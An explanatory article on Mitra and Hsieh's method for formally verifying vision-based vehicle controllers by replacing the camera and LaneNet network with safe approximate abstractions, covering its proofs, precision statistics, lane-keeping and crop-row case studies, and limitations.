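# Sayan Mitra and Chiao Hsieh's method for verifying vision-based controllers with safe approximate abstractions

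## Why a controller that steers by camera is hard to verify

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, instead of trial runs, to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Vehicles that steer by camera are hard to verify because a neural network turns the pictures into the numbers that the steering program uses, and nobody has a usable mathematical description of what that network ought to do. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Li and colleagues proposed replacing the camera and network with a simple function that returns, for each state of the vehicle, a set of possible readings instead of a single one. They fit the centre of each set to data from the real network and choose the set's size so that the vehicle provably stays safe for every reading in it. Then they count how often the real network's readings fall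 inside these sets. All six authors worked at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, where Hsieh was a doctoral student of Sayan Mitra, a professor of electrical and computer engineering.

For a car that keeps to its lane, the safety requirement is easy to state mathematically: the car's distance from the centre line must stay below half the width of the lane. It is harder to state what the network that processes the camera images must do. It should report that the lane centre lies 0.4 m to the left whenever the picture shows this, but a formal requirement would have to define which arrays of pixel values count as such a picture. Wet asphalt, low sun and worn paint all change the pixel values even when the lane centre is still 0.4 m to the left. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* that no formal specification exists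 of which images go with which true state of the world, so there is nothing to prove the network correct against.

No one can check the controller on every possible image. In his doctoral thesis, *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2023), Hsieh counted about 10^362,000 possible colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for vision networks. Road testing also requires a great deal of driving, because dangerous failures are rare. Hsieh cites an estimate that autonomous cars would have to drive some 8.8 billion miles to show that they match the human record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

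### The loop as four functions

Hsieh and colleagues model the vehicle as a system that moves in discrete time steps, and each step passes through four functions. The sensor s takes the vehicle's state x and the environment e (lighting, road surface, lane markings and whatever else affects the picture) and produces an image. The perception function h turns the image into a percept z, a short list of numbers that estimate where the vehicle is. From the percept the controller g computes a control action u, such as a steering angle. The dynamics f then give the next state from the present state and the control action. One trip round the loop is

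x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(s(x(t), e)))).

Other groups use much the same model. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), for example, has the same four parts, but it draws a new environment from an unknown probability distribution at each time step, whereas Hsieh and colleagues hold e constant for a whole run. A constant e suits steady light, such as on an overcast afternoon, better than a road that passes in and out of shade.

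Their main example is a Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle, which they drove in the Gazebo robotics simulator. Its state is its position along the road, its position y across the road and its heading θ. The road is straight and the lane is 4 m wide, so the unsafe set U contains every state with |y| > 2 m. This definition is lenient because y is measured at the middle of the front axle, so a wheel can cross the lane marking before the car counts as unsafe.

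The car's perception software reduces each colour image of 512 × 256 pixels, or 393,216 values, to two numbers: the distance d from the lane centre and the heading error ψ between car and lane. It first runs LaneNet, a published lane-detection network, whose two 18-layer sub-networks pick out the pixels that belong to lane markings and sort them into separate lines. It then uses conventional geometry to fit a polynomial curve to each line, warp the result into a bird's-eye view and calculate d and ψ.

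The controller is the Stanley rule, a standard formula for steering along a path:

δ = ψ + arctan(K·d / v).

Here δ is the steering angle, v the constant forward speed of 2.8 m/s and K a gain of 0.45. The software caps δ at 0.61 radians, about 35°, either way. The first term sets the front wheels parallel to the lane, and the second turns them towards the centre by an amount that grows with the distance. For the dynamics the authors use the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel:

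y(t+1) = y(t) + v·sin(θ(t) + δ)·ΔT

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v·(sin δ / L)·ΔT

with a wheelbase L of 1.75 m and a time step ΔT of 0.1 s. Suppose the car points straight down the road with the lane centre 0.4 m to its left. The rule gives a steering angle of 3.7°, and in one step the car covers 28 cm, moves 1.8 cm closer to the centre and turns by about 0.6°.

An error in ψ changes the steering angle by the same number of degrees, up to the cap. If LaneNet misreads the heading by 5° in the direction that opposes the correction, the error cancels the whole correction for a car 54 cm off centre. With the same error, a car closer to the centre than that moves outwards on that step, while a car 1.2 m off centre still moves inwards. The amount of error the vehicle can tolerate therefore depends on its state, so a single error limit for the network would be too strict in some states or too loose in others.

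### Invariants

A safety proof has to cover every run of the car, however long. The usual tool is an invariant, a set I of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. If we can prove that the car starts in I, and that one pass through the loop from any state in I leads to another state in I, then by induction the car always stays in I. If I and the unsafe set U have no state in common, the car never becomes unsafe.

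The invariant for the induction must cover the car's heading as well as its position, so "the car is in the lane" is not enough, even though it is what we want to prove. A car that is 1.95 m from the centre and heading outwards at 60° is still in the lane. Its controller steers back as hard as the cap allows, but the front axle keeps moving outwards at 25° and is over the line a tenth of a second later. In their main experiment, Hsieh and colleagues require that a tracking error, computed from d and ψ, does not grow from one step to the next.

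The ground truth m*(x) is the percept that a perfect sensor would report in state x. If m*(x) replaces the camera and the network, verification is routine, because the loop contains only a few lines of controller code and a textbook model of motion, and tools handle both well. With the camera and network in the loop, the inductive step requires a statement about the percept h(s(x,e)) for every state x and every environment e.

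### What network verifiers could do in 2022

Researchers had already built many tools for proving facts about neural networks, and twelve teams had entered the field's 2021 competition, but LaneNet was too large for these tools. Hsieh and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a small drone's perception network was already much larger than anything verified in that competition, and they note that their own networks were too. The largest images they knew of in a verified camera-to-controller loop were 16 × 16 pixels in black and white, from a study of aircraft landing.

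The tools checked a different property from the one needed, so a bigger computer would not have been enough. A typical tool takes one input, such as a photograph, and tries to prove that the network's output stays nearly the same for every input within a small distance of it. A successful proof covers that photograph and its near-copies, but not a photograph of the same stretch of road at dusk. A failed proof is hard to interpret because most vision networks have adversarial inputs, which are images with tiny, deliberately chosen alterations that change the output greatly. One such image within that distance makes the proof fail, even if no camera would ever record it.

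A car moves smoothly, so one bad frame shifts it by only a few centimetres. Hsieh and colleagues hoped this would make analysis of the whole vehicle more tolerant of perception errors, but their proof makes little use of it. An inductive invariant must hold at every step, so a percept that breaks it once is outside the guarantee, even if the car would have recovered on the next frame.

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) reports that newer verifiers can handle larger networks. It also notes that safety remains hard to define in the space of images and that approximating the perception module is a practical approach. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) found that most techniques were still limited to bounded changes in pixel values. They address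 the sensor function directly by constructing a mapping from states to images that a verifier can bound.

### The weaker problem

An ideal verification method would take a set of starting states, an unsafe set U and a range of environments E₀, and prove that no run from those states reaches U in any of those environments. It would also help define the operating design domain, the range of conditions in which the vehicle works safely. Hsieh and colleagues consider it unreasonable to look for such a method, because the functions s and h are partly unknown, and so is the list of environmental factors that affect them.

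They instead look for a function M that replaces the camera and the network and assigns to each state x a set M(x) of percepts. M must be *safe*, meaning that with M in the loop, the system provably never reaches U, whichever percept from M(x) the controller receives. It must also be *intelligible*, so that human designers can understand how it behaves, and *precise*, meaning close to the real h(s(x,e)).

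Each demand is easy to meet if one gives up the others. If M(x) is the set of all percepts, it certainly contains whatever the network reports, but a controller that may receive any reading will eventually leave the lane. If M(x) contains exactly the percepts that the real system produces in state x across all environments, M is perfectly precise, but nobody can write it down or prove anything with it. If M(x) contains only the ground truth, the loop is as safe as the ideal car, but the real network will almost never report exactly that value.

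The method treats the camera and the network as one unit. Hsieh explains in the thesis that the boundary between them is the worst place to divide the system, because everything that crosses it is an image. The combined unit takes in a vehicle state x and outputs two numbers. It also has a correct answer, m*(x), which the network alone lacks.

If M(x) contained the real percept in every state and every environment, M would be a strict abstraction, and the safety of the simplified loop would carry over to the real one. Hsieh and colleagues do not prove this. They think the proof would be at least as hard as verifying the network itself, and they estimate the agreement from samples instead. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, a 2021 preprint by Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues, called M an "abstraction", although it too offered only statistical evidence of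 the fit. The published version uses the more accurate term "approximate abstraction of perception", or AAP. Hsieh and colleagues also concede that a firm claim about intelligibility would need user studies, which they did not run.

### Public statements and industrial interest

In Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (January 2024), Mitra argues that testing alone cannot provide a guarantee: "People carry out tests until they've exhausted their resources and patience." His team starts by assuming that the vehicle is safe when perception is perfect, then works out how much perceptual error it can tolerate. Mitra calls the errors within this band "known unknowns". The team then gives a statistical guarantee of whether, and to what degree, a given network stays within the band. The article compares this to driving with a speedometer that is never off by more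 than 5 miles per hour, where a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 below the limit.

Unlike the speedometer, LaneNet has no known maximum error. The article also credits the team with proving that lane-tracking in cars is safe, which is more than the 2022 paper claims. The paper's proof covers the control loop with the abstraction M in place of the real network, and how well M matches that network was measured rather than proved.

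Luca Carlone, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Quanta that perception need only be "good enough so as not to put safety at risk". He saw the team's main contribution as the idea of perception contracts, the later name for bounds of this kind, and the methods for constructing them. Corina Pasareanu, of Carnegie Mellon University and NASA's Ames Research Center, called the end-to-end guarantees "very important". She has a connection to the work, since Hsieh and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by her and two co-authors with the idea of using abstractions or contracts for perception. Carlone's remark that Mitra's team introduced "the entire idea" is therefore too generous.

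Sources differ on how far industrial use has progressed. According to Quanta, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was already testing the guarantees while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. The university's notice of the Quanta article, Illinois in the News' *How to guarantee the safety of autonomous vehicles* (2024), said the carrier landings would happen "soon". Smith (2023), in *NASA ULI Aviate Seminar Brief*, a Sierra Nevada engineer's slides for a NASA-funded research project, described even more modest plans. The slides presented automatic landing, including on ships, as an opportunity for this kind of research, and the proposed flight tests used a small drone, the Voly-10, first in open air and then near obstacles. Smith also noted that a vision-based landing system would have to match current systems, which provide a failure probability below one in ten million.

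Boeing helped to pay for the 2022 research. Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's AI chief technologist, told Quanta that the work with Mitra sought guarantees for lining an aircraft up with the runway and checking that it is clear. He said that simulations with Mitra's algorithm had shown better alignment, and that the next step, planned for later in 2024, was to use it to land an experimental Boeing aeroplane. He said that "most errors happen when we do things that we think we know," and he expected the hard part to be the uncertainty that engineers fail to notice.

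No result from that landing test appears to be public. The closest are ground trials that Boeing (2025) described in June 2025, in which a Cessna Caravan taxied automatically at a NASA facility in California. Boeing's account does not mention Mitra or his method. In *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, Warwick connects the Caravan trials to a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on rules for safety-related AI.

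Mitra's group has continued to work on landing by camera. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) analysed a simulated approach that begins 2.3 km from touchdown, using images from Gazebo and Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports. *FalconWing* (2025), which relies on the group's FalconGym simulator, covers ten landing trials with a real ultra-light indoor plane. Powder on the landing gear marked where the plane touched down. Mitra's home page still lists a Boeing-funded project on the safety of learning-enabled control systems as current.

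## How the approximation is built and what is proved about it

The proof for the simplified loop applies to the real car only if M contains the real percepts, which Hsieh and colleagues estimate but do not prove.

### Containing the real percepts

M is an *abstraction* of the camera and network if

h(s(x,e)) ∈ M(x) for every state x and every environment e.

In the simplified loop that Hsieh and colleagues analyse, the next state can be any member of the set

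{ f(x, g(z)) : z ∈ M(x) }.

They prove in Proposition 1 that if M is an abstraction, every run of the real loop is also a run of this simplified loop. When both loops are in state x, the real percept belongs to M(x), so the controller in the simplified loop can receive the same percept and move the car to the same next state. Repeating this at each step reproduces the whole run. Any invariant of the simplified loop therefore also holds for the real loop.

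An unsafe run of the simplified loop does not show that the real car is unsafe, because the simplified loop also has runs that no real car would produce, such as runs where the percept jumps from one edge of M(x) to the other ten times a second. Letting the loop pick a new percept at each step also has an advantage. Because M(x) must contain the percept for every environment, a true abstraction would also cover a road that passes in and out of shade, even though the model of the real loop holds e constant.

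### Keeping the loop safe

M *preserves* a set of states I if

f(x, g(z)) ∈ I for every x in I and every z in M(x).

This is the inductive step of an invariant proof, with a set of percepts in place of the single correct one. Ordinary verification tools can handle it because it does not involve images, the network or the environment. If M preserves I and is also an abstraction, a real car that starts in I never leaves it.

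The argument needs M to contain the real percepts only for states in I, because a car that starts in I stays in I. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, build this restriction into their definition of a perception contract, which has two conditions. *Conformance* means that M contains the real percepts for states in the invariant and a stated range of environments, and *correctness* means that M keeps the system in the invariant.

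In their 2021 preprint, Hsieh and colleagues let M depend on the environment e as well as on x, although their formula for M never used e. The 2022 version drops e and keeps the definition of an abstraction only as motivation. It also renames the algorithm that constructs M, from ComputeAbstraction to ComputeAAP, to match the new term "approximate abstraction".

### Fitting the centre

ComputeAAP works on one cell of the state space at a time. For the car, the authors divide the region within 1.2 m of the lane centre and 15° of straight ahead into a grid, with 8 strips across the lane and 5, 10 or 20 bands of heading. For a state x in cell i, M(x) is the ball

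{ z : ‖z − (A·m*(x) + b)‖ ≤ r },

where the matrix A, the vector b and the radius r belong to that cell. A percept has two components here, so the ball is a disc in the plane of d and ψ. Each cell needs seven numbers (four for A, two for b and one for r), and the finest grid needs 1,120.

The centre of the disc is the network's typical output for a given ground truth. ComputeAAP takes images from the cell, pairs each image's ground truth with the percept the real vision system computed from that image, and fits A and b by linear regression. The simulator rendered the training images, which are spread evenly over the states in each cell and show roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. On a real vehicle, an accurate second sensor such as GPS could supply the ground truth.

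If the fitted A is the identity matrix and the fitted b is (0.05, 0), the network typically places the lane centre 5 cm too far to the left. The paper's plots show that LaneNet has such biases and that they differ from cell to cell, which is a good reason to fit each cell separately.

### Sizing the radius

The scatter of the network's readings around the centre plays no part in the choice of radius. The radius depends on the controller and the dynamics, and on the data only through the fitted centre. A routine called MinDist looks for the closest percept that would break the invariant:

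r* = the minimum of ‖z − (A·m*(x) + b)‖ over all states x in the cell and all percepts z for which f(x, g(z)) is outside I.

MinDist passes this problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. Gurobi optimises over the state and the percept together, so it finds the worst state in the cell, and that state determines the radius used for the whole cell. The problem includes a set of equations for each branch of the controller's code: steering capped to the left, capped to the right, or uncapped.

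For the car, z breaks the invariant when the tracking error rises. This error is V = √(d² + ψ²), where d is the offset in metres and ψ is the heading error in radians, calculated from the ground truth before and after the step. An offset of 1 m therefore counts as much as a heading error of 57°.

A numerical solver may stop slightly above the true minimum, but it reports a bound on this error. MinDist subtracts the bound from the solver's answer, which puts r just below r*. If the solver proves that no percept could break the invariant from any state in the cell, r is infinite and M(x) contains every percept. The computation took 7 to 10 seconds per cell on average, and about 18 to 23 minutes for the 160 cells of the finest grid.

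Making r as large as the proof allows gives the real percepts the best chance of falling inside the disc.

### A worked example

The following illustrative figures are calculated from the car's published constants and are not themselves published results. They assume an unbiased network, so the disc is centred on the ground truth. The position y is positive to the left of the lane centre, which gives d = −y and ψ = −θ.

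A car 1 m to the left of the centre and pointing straight down the road has ground truth d = −1 and ψ = 0, so V = 1. With this percept the controller steers by arctan(−0.45/2.8) = −0.159 radians, or 9.1° to the right. One step later the car is 0.956 m from the centre and points 1.5° towards it, and V has fallen to about 0.956.

Now suppose that the network reports something else and the controller chooses some other steering angle δ. After one step,

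V² = (1 + 0.28 sin δ)² + (0.16 sin δ)² = 1 + 0.56 sin δ + 0.104 sin² δ.

This exceeds 1 exactly when δ is positive, meaning the car steers left, away from the centre. The unsafe percepts are therefore those with ψ + arctan(0.161·d) > 0. The one nearest the ground truth is at about d = −0.976, ψ = 0.156, which is 0.157 away, so the safe radius in this state is just under 0.16.

This radius allows an error of almost 9° in heading alone, which is nearly all that the controller can tolerate. It allows an error of only 16 cm in distance alone, far less than the controller could tolerate. If the heading estimate is right, the car steers towards the centre line unless the network places it on the wrong side, which takes an error of 1 m. A disc is equally wide in every direction, so the small tolerance for heading limits the allowance for distance. Hsieh and colleagues note that the construction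 also works with other norms and with rescaled coordinates, which would allow a longer, flatter shape.

The tolerance shrinks almost in proportion to the distance from the centre. At y = 0.1 m the correct steering angle is 0.9°, a heading error of the same size cancels it, and the safe radius is about 0.016. The radius for a whole cell is the safe radius at its worst state. For a cell that covers distances from 0.9 to 1.2 m and headings from straight ahead to 3° outwards, the worst state is a car at 0.9 m pointing straight ahead, which gives a radius of about 0.14.

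### Propositions 2 and 3

Proposition 2 is meant to establish that the discs contain no unsafe percepts, and Proposition 3 that M therefore preserves I. For any state x in I, every percept in M(x) lies within r of the centre of the disc for x's cell, and every percept that would take the car out of I lies at least r* from that centre. Since r is smaller than r*, no percept in M(x) can take the car out of I.

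As printed in 2022, however, Proposition 2 is too strong. It states that no disc in a cell contains a percept that is unsafe in even one of the cell's states. This does not follow from MinDist, which compares each state's disc only with the percepts that are unsafe in that state.

The cell in the last example shows the difference. For the car at 0.9 m pointing straight ahead, the percept d = −0.9, ψ = 0.12 lies inside the disc. The car steers 1.4° inwards and V falls. Another car in the same cell, also at 0.9 m, points 3° outwards. Given the same percept, it also steers 1.4° inwards, which is not enough, and V rises from 0.902 to 0.909.

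In his thesis, Hsieh restates the result with a separate set of unsafe percepts for each state. MinDist does establish this version, which is enough for Proposition 3 because a car in state x only receives percepts from the disc for x. The slip therefore does not affect the conclusion.

### Checking the C code

The propositions are about mathematical functions, but a car runs a program, so Hsieh and colleagues repeated the check on C code. They used CBMC, a tool that searches for inputs on which a C program violates a stated condition. They wrote M as a contract, a function that can return any percept in the corresponding disc, and combined it with C versions of the controller and the bicycle model. CBMC verified the invariant for all the AAPs they had computed.

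A proof about the controller's formula does not automatically apply to its code. Their example is the arctangent in the steering rule. The formula contains arctan(K·d/v), which is undefined when the speed v is zero, but programmers usually write atan2(K·d, v), a library function that takes the two numbers separately and accepts zero for v. The two expressions have the same value at this car's constant 2.8 m/s, but the difference would matter for a controller that also had to handle a stationary car.

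The CBMC check helps guard against mistakes in the optimisation or in the translation to code. It adds no evidence about the camera or the network, since M has replaced both.

### Cells where M is empty

The regression can fit a centre that is itself an unsafe percept. At y = 0.1 m, this happens if the network typically misreads the heading by 1° in the wrong direction. The smallest distance to an unsafe percept is then zero, so r falls below zero and M(x) is empty. One such state makes M empty for its whole cell.

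If M(x) contains no percepts for the states in a cell, M still "preserves I" there, but only vacuously, because the definition is a condition on every percept in M(x). The simplified loop has no next state from that cell, so Proposition 3 is true there but gives no information about the car. The code check has the same weakness, because a tool that assumes a contract no percept can satisfy will accept any conclusion.

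Even when the network has no bias, M is empty in every cell that includes a perfectly centred and aligned car. In that state V = 0 and any steering makes V rise, so the safe radius is zero. Mitra and Hsieh acknowledge the problem and give these cells a precision of zero. The empty cells therefore show up in the measurements but not in the statement that M preserves the invariant.

### Cars that leave the grid

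Proposition 3 also assumes that the cells cover all of I. In the car experiment, the cells do not cover enough of I for the safety proof.

The 2022 paper defines I as the set of states from which one step with perfect percepts does not raise V. With the published constants, this includes every state in the grid, where such a step lowers V by at least 4%. The limit on how far the car is from the centre has to come from the condition that MinDist enforces, that V does not rise from one step to the next, because belonging to I does not by itself limit that distance. Hsieh's thesis explains that if V never rises, then for any number ρ, a car that starts with V ≤ ρ keeps V ≤ ρ.

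The experiment's starting states fill the grid, and V is largest at the corners, where it reaches 1.23. If V never rose, every car would stay within 1.23 m of the centre, inside the 2 m limit. However, V ≤ 1.23 also allows headings of up to 70°, and M is undefined beyond 15°, where the grid ends.

The simplified loop can leave the grid. In the illustration with an unbiased network, a car 1 m to the left of the centre might point 14.9° towards it while the network outputs a heading error of only 7.4°. This percept is 0.13 from the true value, and the radius for the cell is about 0.17, so M allows it. The controller then steers slightly further to the right. A tenth of a second later, the car points 15.2° towards the centre and is outside the grid, although V has fallen from 1.03 to 0.96. The car is still approaching the centre, so it is in no immediate danger, but the induction cannot continue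 from there.

Two changes could each close the gap. One is to extend the cells to cover every state with V ≤ ρ, for some ρ between 1.23 and 2, which would require training images at headings of 70° or more. The other is to have MinDist also treat leaving the grid as a violation. The grid would then be the invariant, and the car would provably stay within 1.2 m of the centre as long as its percepts stayed inside M and no cell was empty. This would shrink the discs at the edges. In the cell from 0.9 to 1.2 m with headings of 12° to 15° inwards, the radius would drop from about 0.17 to 0.07, and fewer of the network's real readings would fall inside the disc.

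## How often the real vision system stays inside the approximation

Hsieh and colleagues measure how often LaneNet's readings fall inside the discs with a number they call *precision*.

### Precision and its margin of error

Precision is defined separately for each cell. The tester picks a range of environments and a probability distribution D over those environments and the states in the cell. The precision p is the probability that the real percept, for a state and environment drawn from D, lies inside M(x). To estimate p, Hsieh and colleagues draw N test images from D and run the vision system on each. The empirical precision p̂ is the fraction of percepts that lie inside M(x).

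Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sample averages, limits how far p̂ can overstate p. With probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2N).

Here δ is the accepted chance of error, not the steering angle. The bound requires independent samples but no assumptions about the network or the distribution of its errors. Hsieh and colleagues use at least 300 images per cell and δ = 0.1, which gives a margin of 0.062. Certifying 90% precision in a cell therefore requires an observed precision of about 96%, or 289 out of 300 images.

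This confidence holds for each cell separately. On a grid of 160 cells, each bound has up to a 10% chance of being wrong, so up to 16 could be wrong on average. For all 160 bounds to hold together with 90% confidence, each cell can use only δ = 0.1/160, which increases the margin to about 0.11. Even a cell with all 300 percepts inside the disc would then be certified at only 89%. Hoeffding's inequality is loose for scores near 100%, and an exact binomial calculation would certify the same cell at about 97.6% from the same images.

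### Why precision is not the probability of a safe drive

Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating precision as the probability that the whole system is safe, because they do not know how D relates to the states and environments a real car encounters. Their D is uniform, so all positions and headings in a cell are equally likely, as are all types of road and lighting. A car that tracks its lane well spends most of its time near the centre. It may reach the outer cells mainly when something has already gone wrong, such as LaneNet making errors on that stretch of road.

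A drive also depends on many percepts in a row. The controller uses ten per second, so a precision of 90% means that on average one percept per second falls outside M. If the errors were independent, a three-second drive would have a 4% chance of keeping all 30 percepts inside. But consecutive frames look nearly the same, so an error on one frame will probably recur on the next. Such errors come in fewer but longer bursts, and a long burst pushes the car further off course than a single bad frame. Precision doesn't measure this effect, because the test images are drawn separately.

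A percept outside M can still be harmless. Astorga and colleagues measured how many such percepts a disc leaves out, and found many. They built AAPs for 40 regions of the lane-keeping problem and checked which of LaneNet's harmless readings fell inside, counting a reading as harmless if it preserved a slightly relaxed invariant. In regions where every reading was harmless, the AAPs contained 95% of them on average and 64% in the worst region. Where some readings were harmful, the AAPs contained only 51% of the harmless ones on average, and none in the worst region. A low score can therefore mean that the disc is too small or badly shaped, even if LaneNet is accurate enough for safe steering.

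Calculating a probability for a whole drive requires a model of how the vision system's estimates affect successive states. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* builds one by putting confidence intervals on the probabilities of different estimates. A model checker then computes an upper bound on the chance that a run breaks the requirement. A separate step estimates how likely a new environment is to fit the model.

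### The lane-keeping results

The lane-keeping study took place entirely in the Gazebo simulator. The main test set has the same mix of three road types and two kinds of lighting as the training images. A second test set contains only the two-lane road. Hsieh and colleagues report these computing times:

| Grid | Size of a cell | Three road types | One road type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 0.3 m × 6° | 271 s | 364 s |
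| 8 × 10 | 0.3 m × 3° | 617 s | 765 s |
| 8 × 20 | 0.3 m × 1.5° | 1,097 s | 1,351 s |

The total grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells, and so does the number of images needed. At 300 images per cell, the finest grid needs at least 48,000 for testing.

The paper presents the scores as heatmaps, with darker green for higher precision. Finer grids score better, and several cells on the finest grid exceed 90%. Smaller cells help because a linear fit follows the network's bias more closely over a short interval, and because a small cell is less likely to contain a bad state that shrinks the radius for the other states in it.

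Scores also rise when the test set contains only the two-lane road. LaneNet's readings scatter less when the scenery varies less, so more of them fit inside a disc of the same size. The paper doesn't make clear whether the discs were also refitted to the two-lane images. It lists separate computing times for the two cases, which suggests refitting, but it attributes the improvement to the same radius covering more readings. Either way, a precision score depends on the test conditions. A score from six combinations of road and light in a simulator is little evidence of how the network would perform in rain or with worn lane paint.

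Even in the good cells, a precision of 90% allows one percept in ten to fall outside M. The paper's introduction therefore goes too far when it states that the whole system is safe there because M is "likely to be an exact abstraction" of the real perception.

### Fifty short drives

Hsieh and colleagues also tested whether a car driven by the AAP behaves like one driven by LaneNet. They took the least precise AAP, from the 8 × 5 grid, and fed the controller a random percept from M(x) at each time step. They then compared the results with runs from the same starting states using LaneNet and using perfect perception. There were 50 runs of three seconds each, with the car starting 0.6 to 0.9 m from the lane centre and within 3° of straight ahead.

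The tracking error V was biased in both the AAP and LaneNet runs, compared with perfect perception. The two had similar average V when it was calculated from the percepts, and their average true V was even closer. The paper concludes that the simplified loop closely approximates the real one on average.

This is a fairly mild test because random percepts from a disc tend to cancel out over 30 steps, while the safety proof must hold for the worst percept at every step. The starting states also avoid the cells where the AAP does badly. By the end of a run, a car with perfect perception is about 15 to 23 cm from the centre and within about 3° of straight ahead. It is then in the same cell as a perfectly centred and aligned car, where M should be empty. The paper does not explain which percept the simulation used there.

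### The hole at the lane centre

All six heatmaps have a white patch of low scores around the lane centre, where the car is safest. Scores are low there because the rule that V may never rise leaves almost no tolerance for error. Hsieh and colleagues compare the loop to a controller with coarse sensors, which can bring a system close to its target but cannot hold it exactly there. They consider the patch unimportant in practice because a car in these states is centred and aligned.

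Tests with other error functions support the view that the hole comes from the rule, since the low scores moved with the choice of V while the network stayed the same. With V₂ = |d|, which ignores heading, the white area becomes a band along the whole centre line. With V₁ = |ψ + arctan(K·d/v)|, it becomes a diagonal band. V₁ is the size of the steering angle that the Stanley rule would choose before the cap, so it is zero whenever the controller would hold the wheels straight. This is the case for a car 1 m left of the centre and pointing 9° towards it. The car is returning to the centre as it should, but any misreading that turns the wheels makes V₁ rise.

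The hole disappears when Hsieh and colleagues require only that V never exceeds 1.27, rather than that it never rises. This kind of limit, called a barrier, must lie between 1.23 and 2 to cover the starting states and exclude the edge of the lane. The weaker rule still keeps the car in the lane, but no longer requires it to move towards the centre.

The 2022 paper describes this test as using AAPs built on the three grids, but Hsieh writes in his thesis that the states were not divided and that a single optimisation covered every state with V ≤ 1.27. A single optimisation gives one radius for all states. It also covers headings beyond 15°, so the induction would no longer fail when the car turns past the edge of the grid.

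If each cell had its own radius, the high scores would be weak evidence of LaneNet's accuracy over most of the map. Given the car's published constants, no steering command can push V past 1.27 in one step from any grid state within 0.9 m of the centre. M would therefore contain every percept there, and those cells would score 100% whatever LaneNet output. According to the thesis, the barrier maps use only the two-lane road.

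### The corners, where the real car leaves the road

Two corners of the map stay white under the barrier rule. They represent a car near the left edge of the lane pointing further left, and a car near the right edge pointing further right. Hsieh and colleagues call these the truly unsafe states.

In the group's 2023 paper, Astorga and colleagues report that when the car is at the edge of the road and the camera faces away from the centre, LaneNet often fails and the controller steers the car off the road. Some images in their training set already show this. They describe the lane-keeping system and the crop-row robot, with their current networks, as "evidently not safe".

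The experiment's starting states include these corners, so the real car does not meet the safety requirement from every state where it is supposed to start, even though the simplified loop passes its checks. In the 2022 analysis, only the low precision scores show this problem.

Astorga and colleagues show one way LaneNet can go wrong. A car is in the rightmost lane of a three-lane road, close to the middle lane and pointing towards it. LaneNet detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one. The controller keeps the car on its current heading when it should steer right. This misreading breaks the invariant at higher speed but not at low speed.

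They also distinguished the corners from the hole at the centre by testing LaneNet's readings directly, without discs. They divided 24,144 simulated images among 40 regions and checked whether each reading preserved the invariant. Under the strict rule that V may never rise, 22 regions had no harmful readings. When they allowed V to rise as long as it stayed at or below 1.0, 30 regions had none. None of the ten regions that still failed was near the centre.

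### Fewer cells

Grids become impractical as a percept gains components. With eight divisions per component, two components need 64 cells and six need 262,144. Hsieh and colleagues therefore tried cells based on V. They split the plane of d and ψ into four quadrants and cut each quadrant into eight bands of increasing V, which makes 32 cells. Each added component doubles the number of quadrants but not the number of bands per quadrant, so six components would need only 512 cells.

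They tried this with three versions of V, each based on a different way of measuring distance in the plane. All three maps had low scores around the centre and in the same two corners.

### The crop-row robot

The second case study uses CropFollow, a navigation system for a small robot that drives under the leaves between two rows of crops. A ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, estimates the robot's distance d from the middle of the row and its heading error ψ. The robot turns by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds, so the controller sets a rate of turn instead of a steering angle.

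The rows are 0.76 m apart. Hsieh and colleagues count the robot as unsafe if it is more than 0.38 m from the middle, where it would hit the corn, or more than 30° off course, where the network becomes highly inaccurate. The 0.38 m limit is half the row width, so it leaves no room for the robot's own width. Their 2021 preprint put the collision limit at 0.228 m, which the published version keeps as the edge of the grid.

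The simulated images show five fields, with corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. The grids have 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. The heatmaps look much like those for the car. Precision improves with finer cells, a white band crosses the middle, and the two corners where the robot is near a row and facing it are white. So the same method works with a different network, vehicle and setting, although these images also come from Gazebo.

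The safety argument is weaker for the robot than for the car because Hsieh and colleagues use the error function V₁ for the robot, which gives little weight to its distance from the middle of the row. With the robot's published constants, an offset of 0.228 m counts only as much as a heading error of 1.3°. Requiring that V₁ not rise therefore does not keep the robot away from the corn. For example, a robot that is 0.2 m off centre and heading 10° outwards at 1 m/s can satisfy this rule by turning back at only about 1° per second, and it would hit the corn in just over a second. In later work on the same robot, Astorga and colleagues instead use V = √((3d + 0.75ψ)² + (2ψ)²), and a limit on this function also limits the distance from the middle of the row.

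## What the guarantee assumes, and how later work handles it

The safety proof carries over to a real vehicle only if the percepts stay inside M, the tests covered the environments the vehicle meets, someone knew the ground truth, and the equations of motion are accurate. Mitra's group has since worked on the first three conditions, but much less on the equations of motion.

### Percepts that fall outside M

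In 2023, Astorga and colleagues split the safety argument into correctness, which engineers can prove, and conformance, which they can only test. Their perception contract is a logical condition on the ground truth and the network's estimate of it.

An AAP divides the work in the same way, but its discs leave out many harmless readings. Astorga and colleagues wanted contracts that contain every harmless reading in the training data, so they replaced the disc with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on sums and differences of the true and estimated values.

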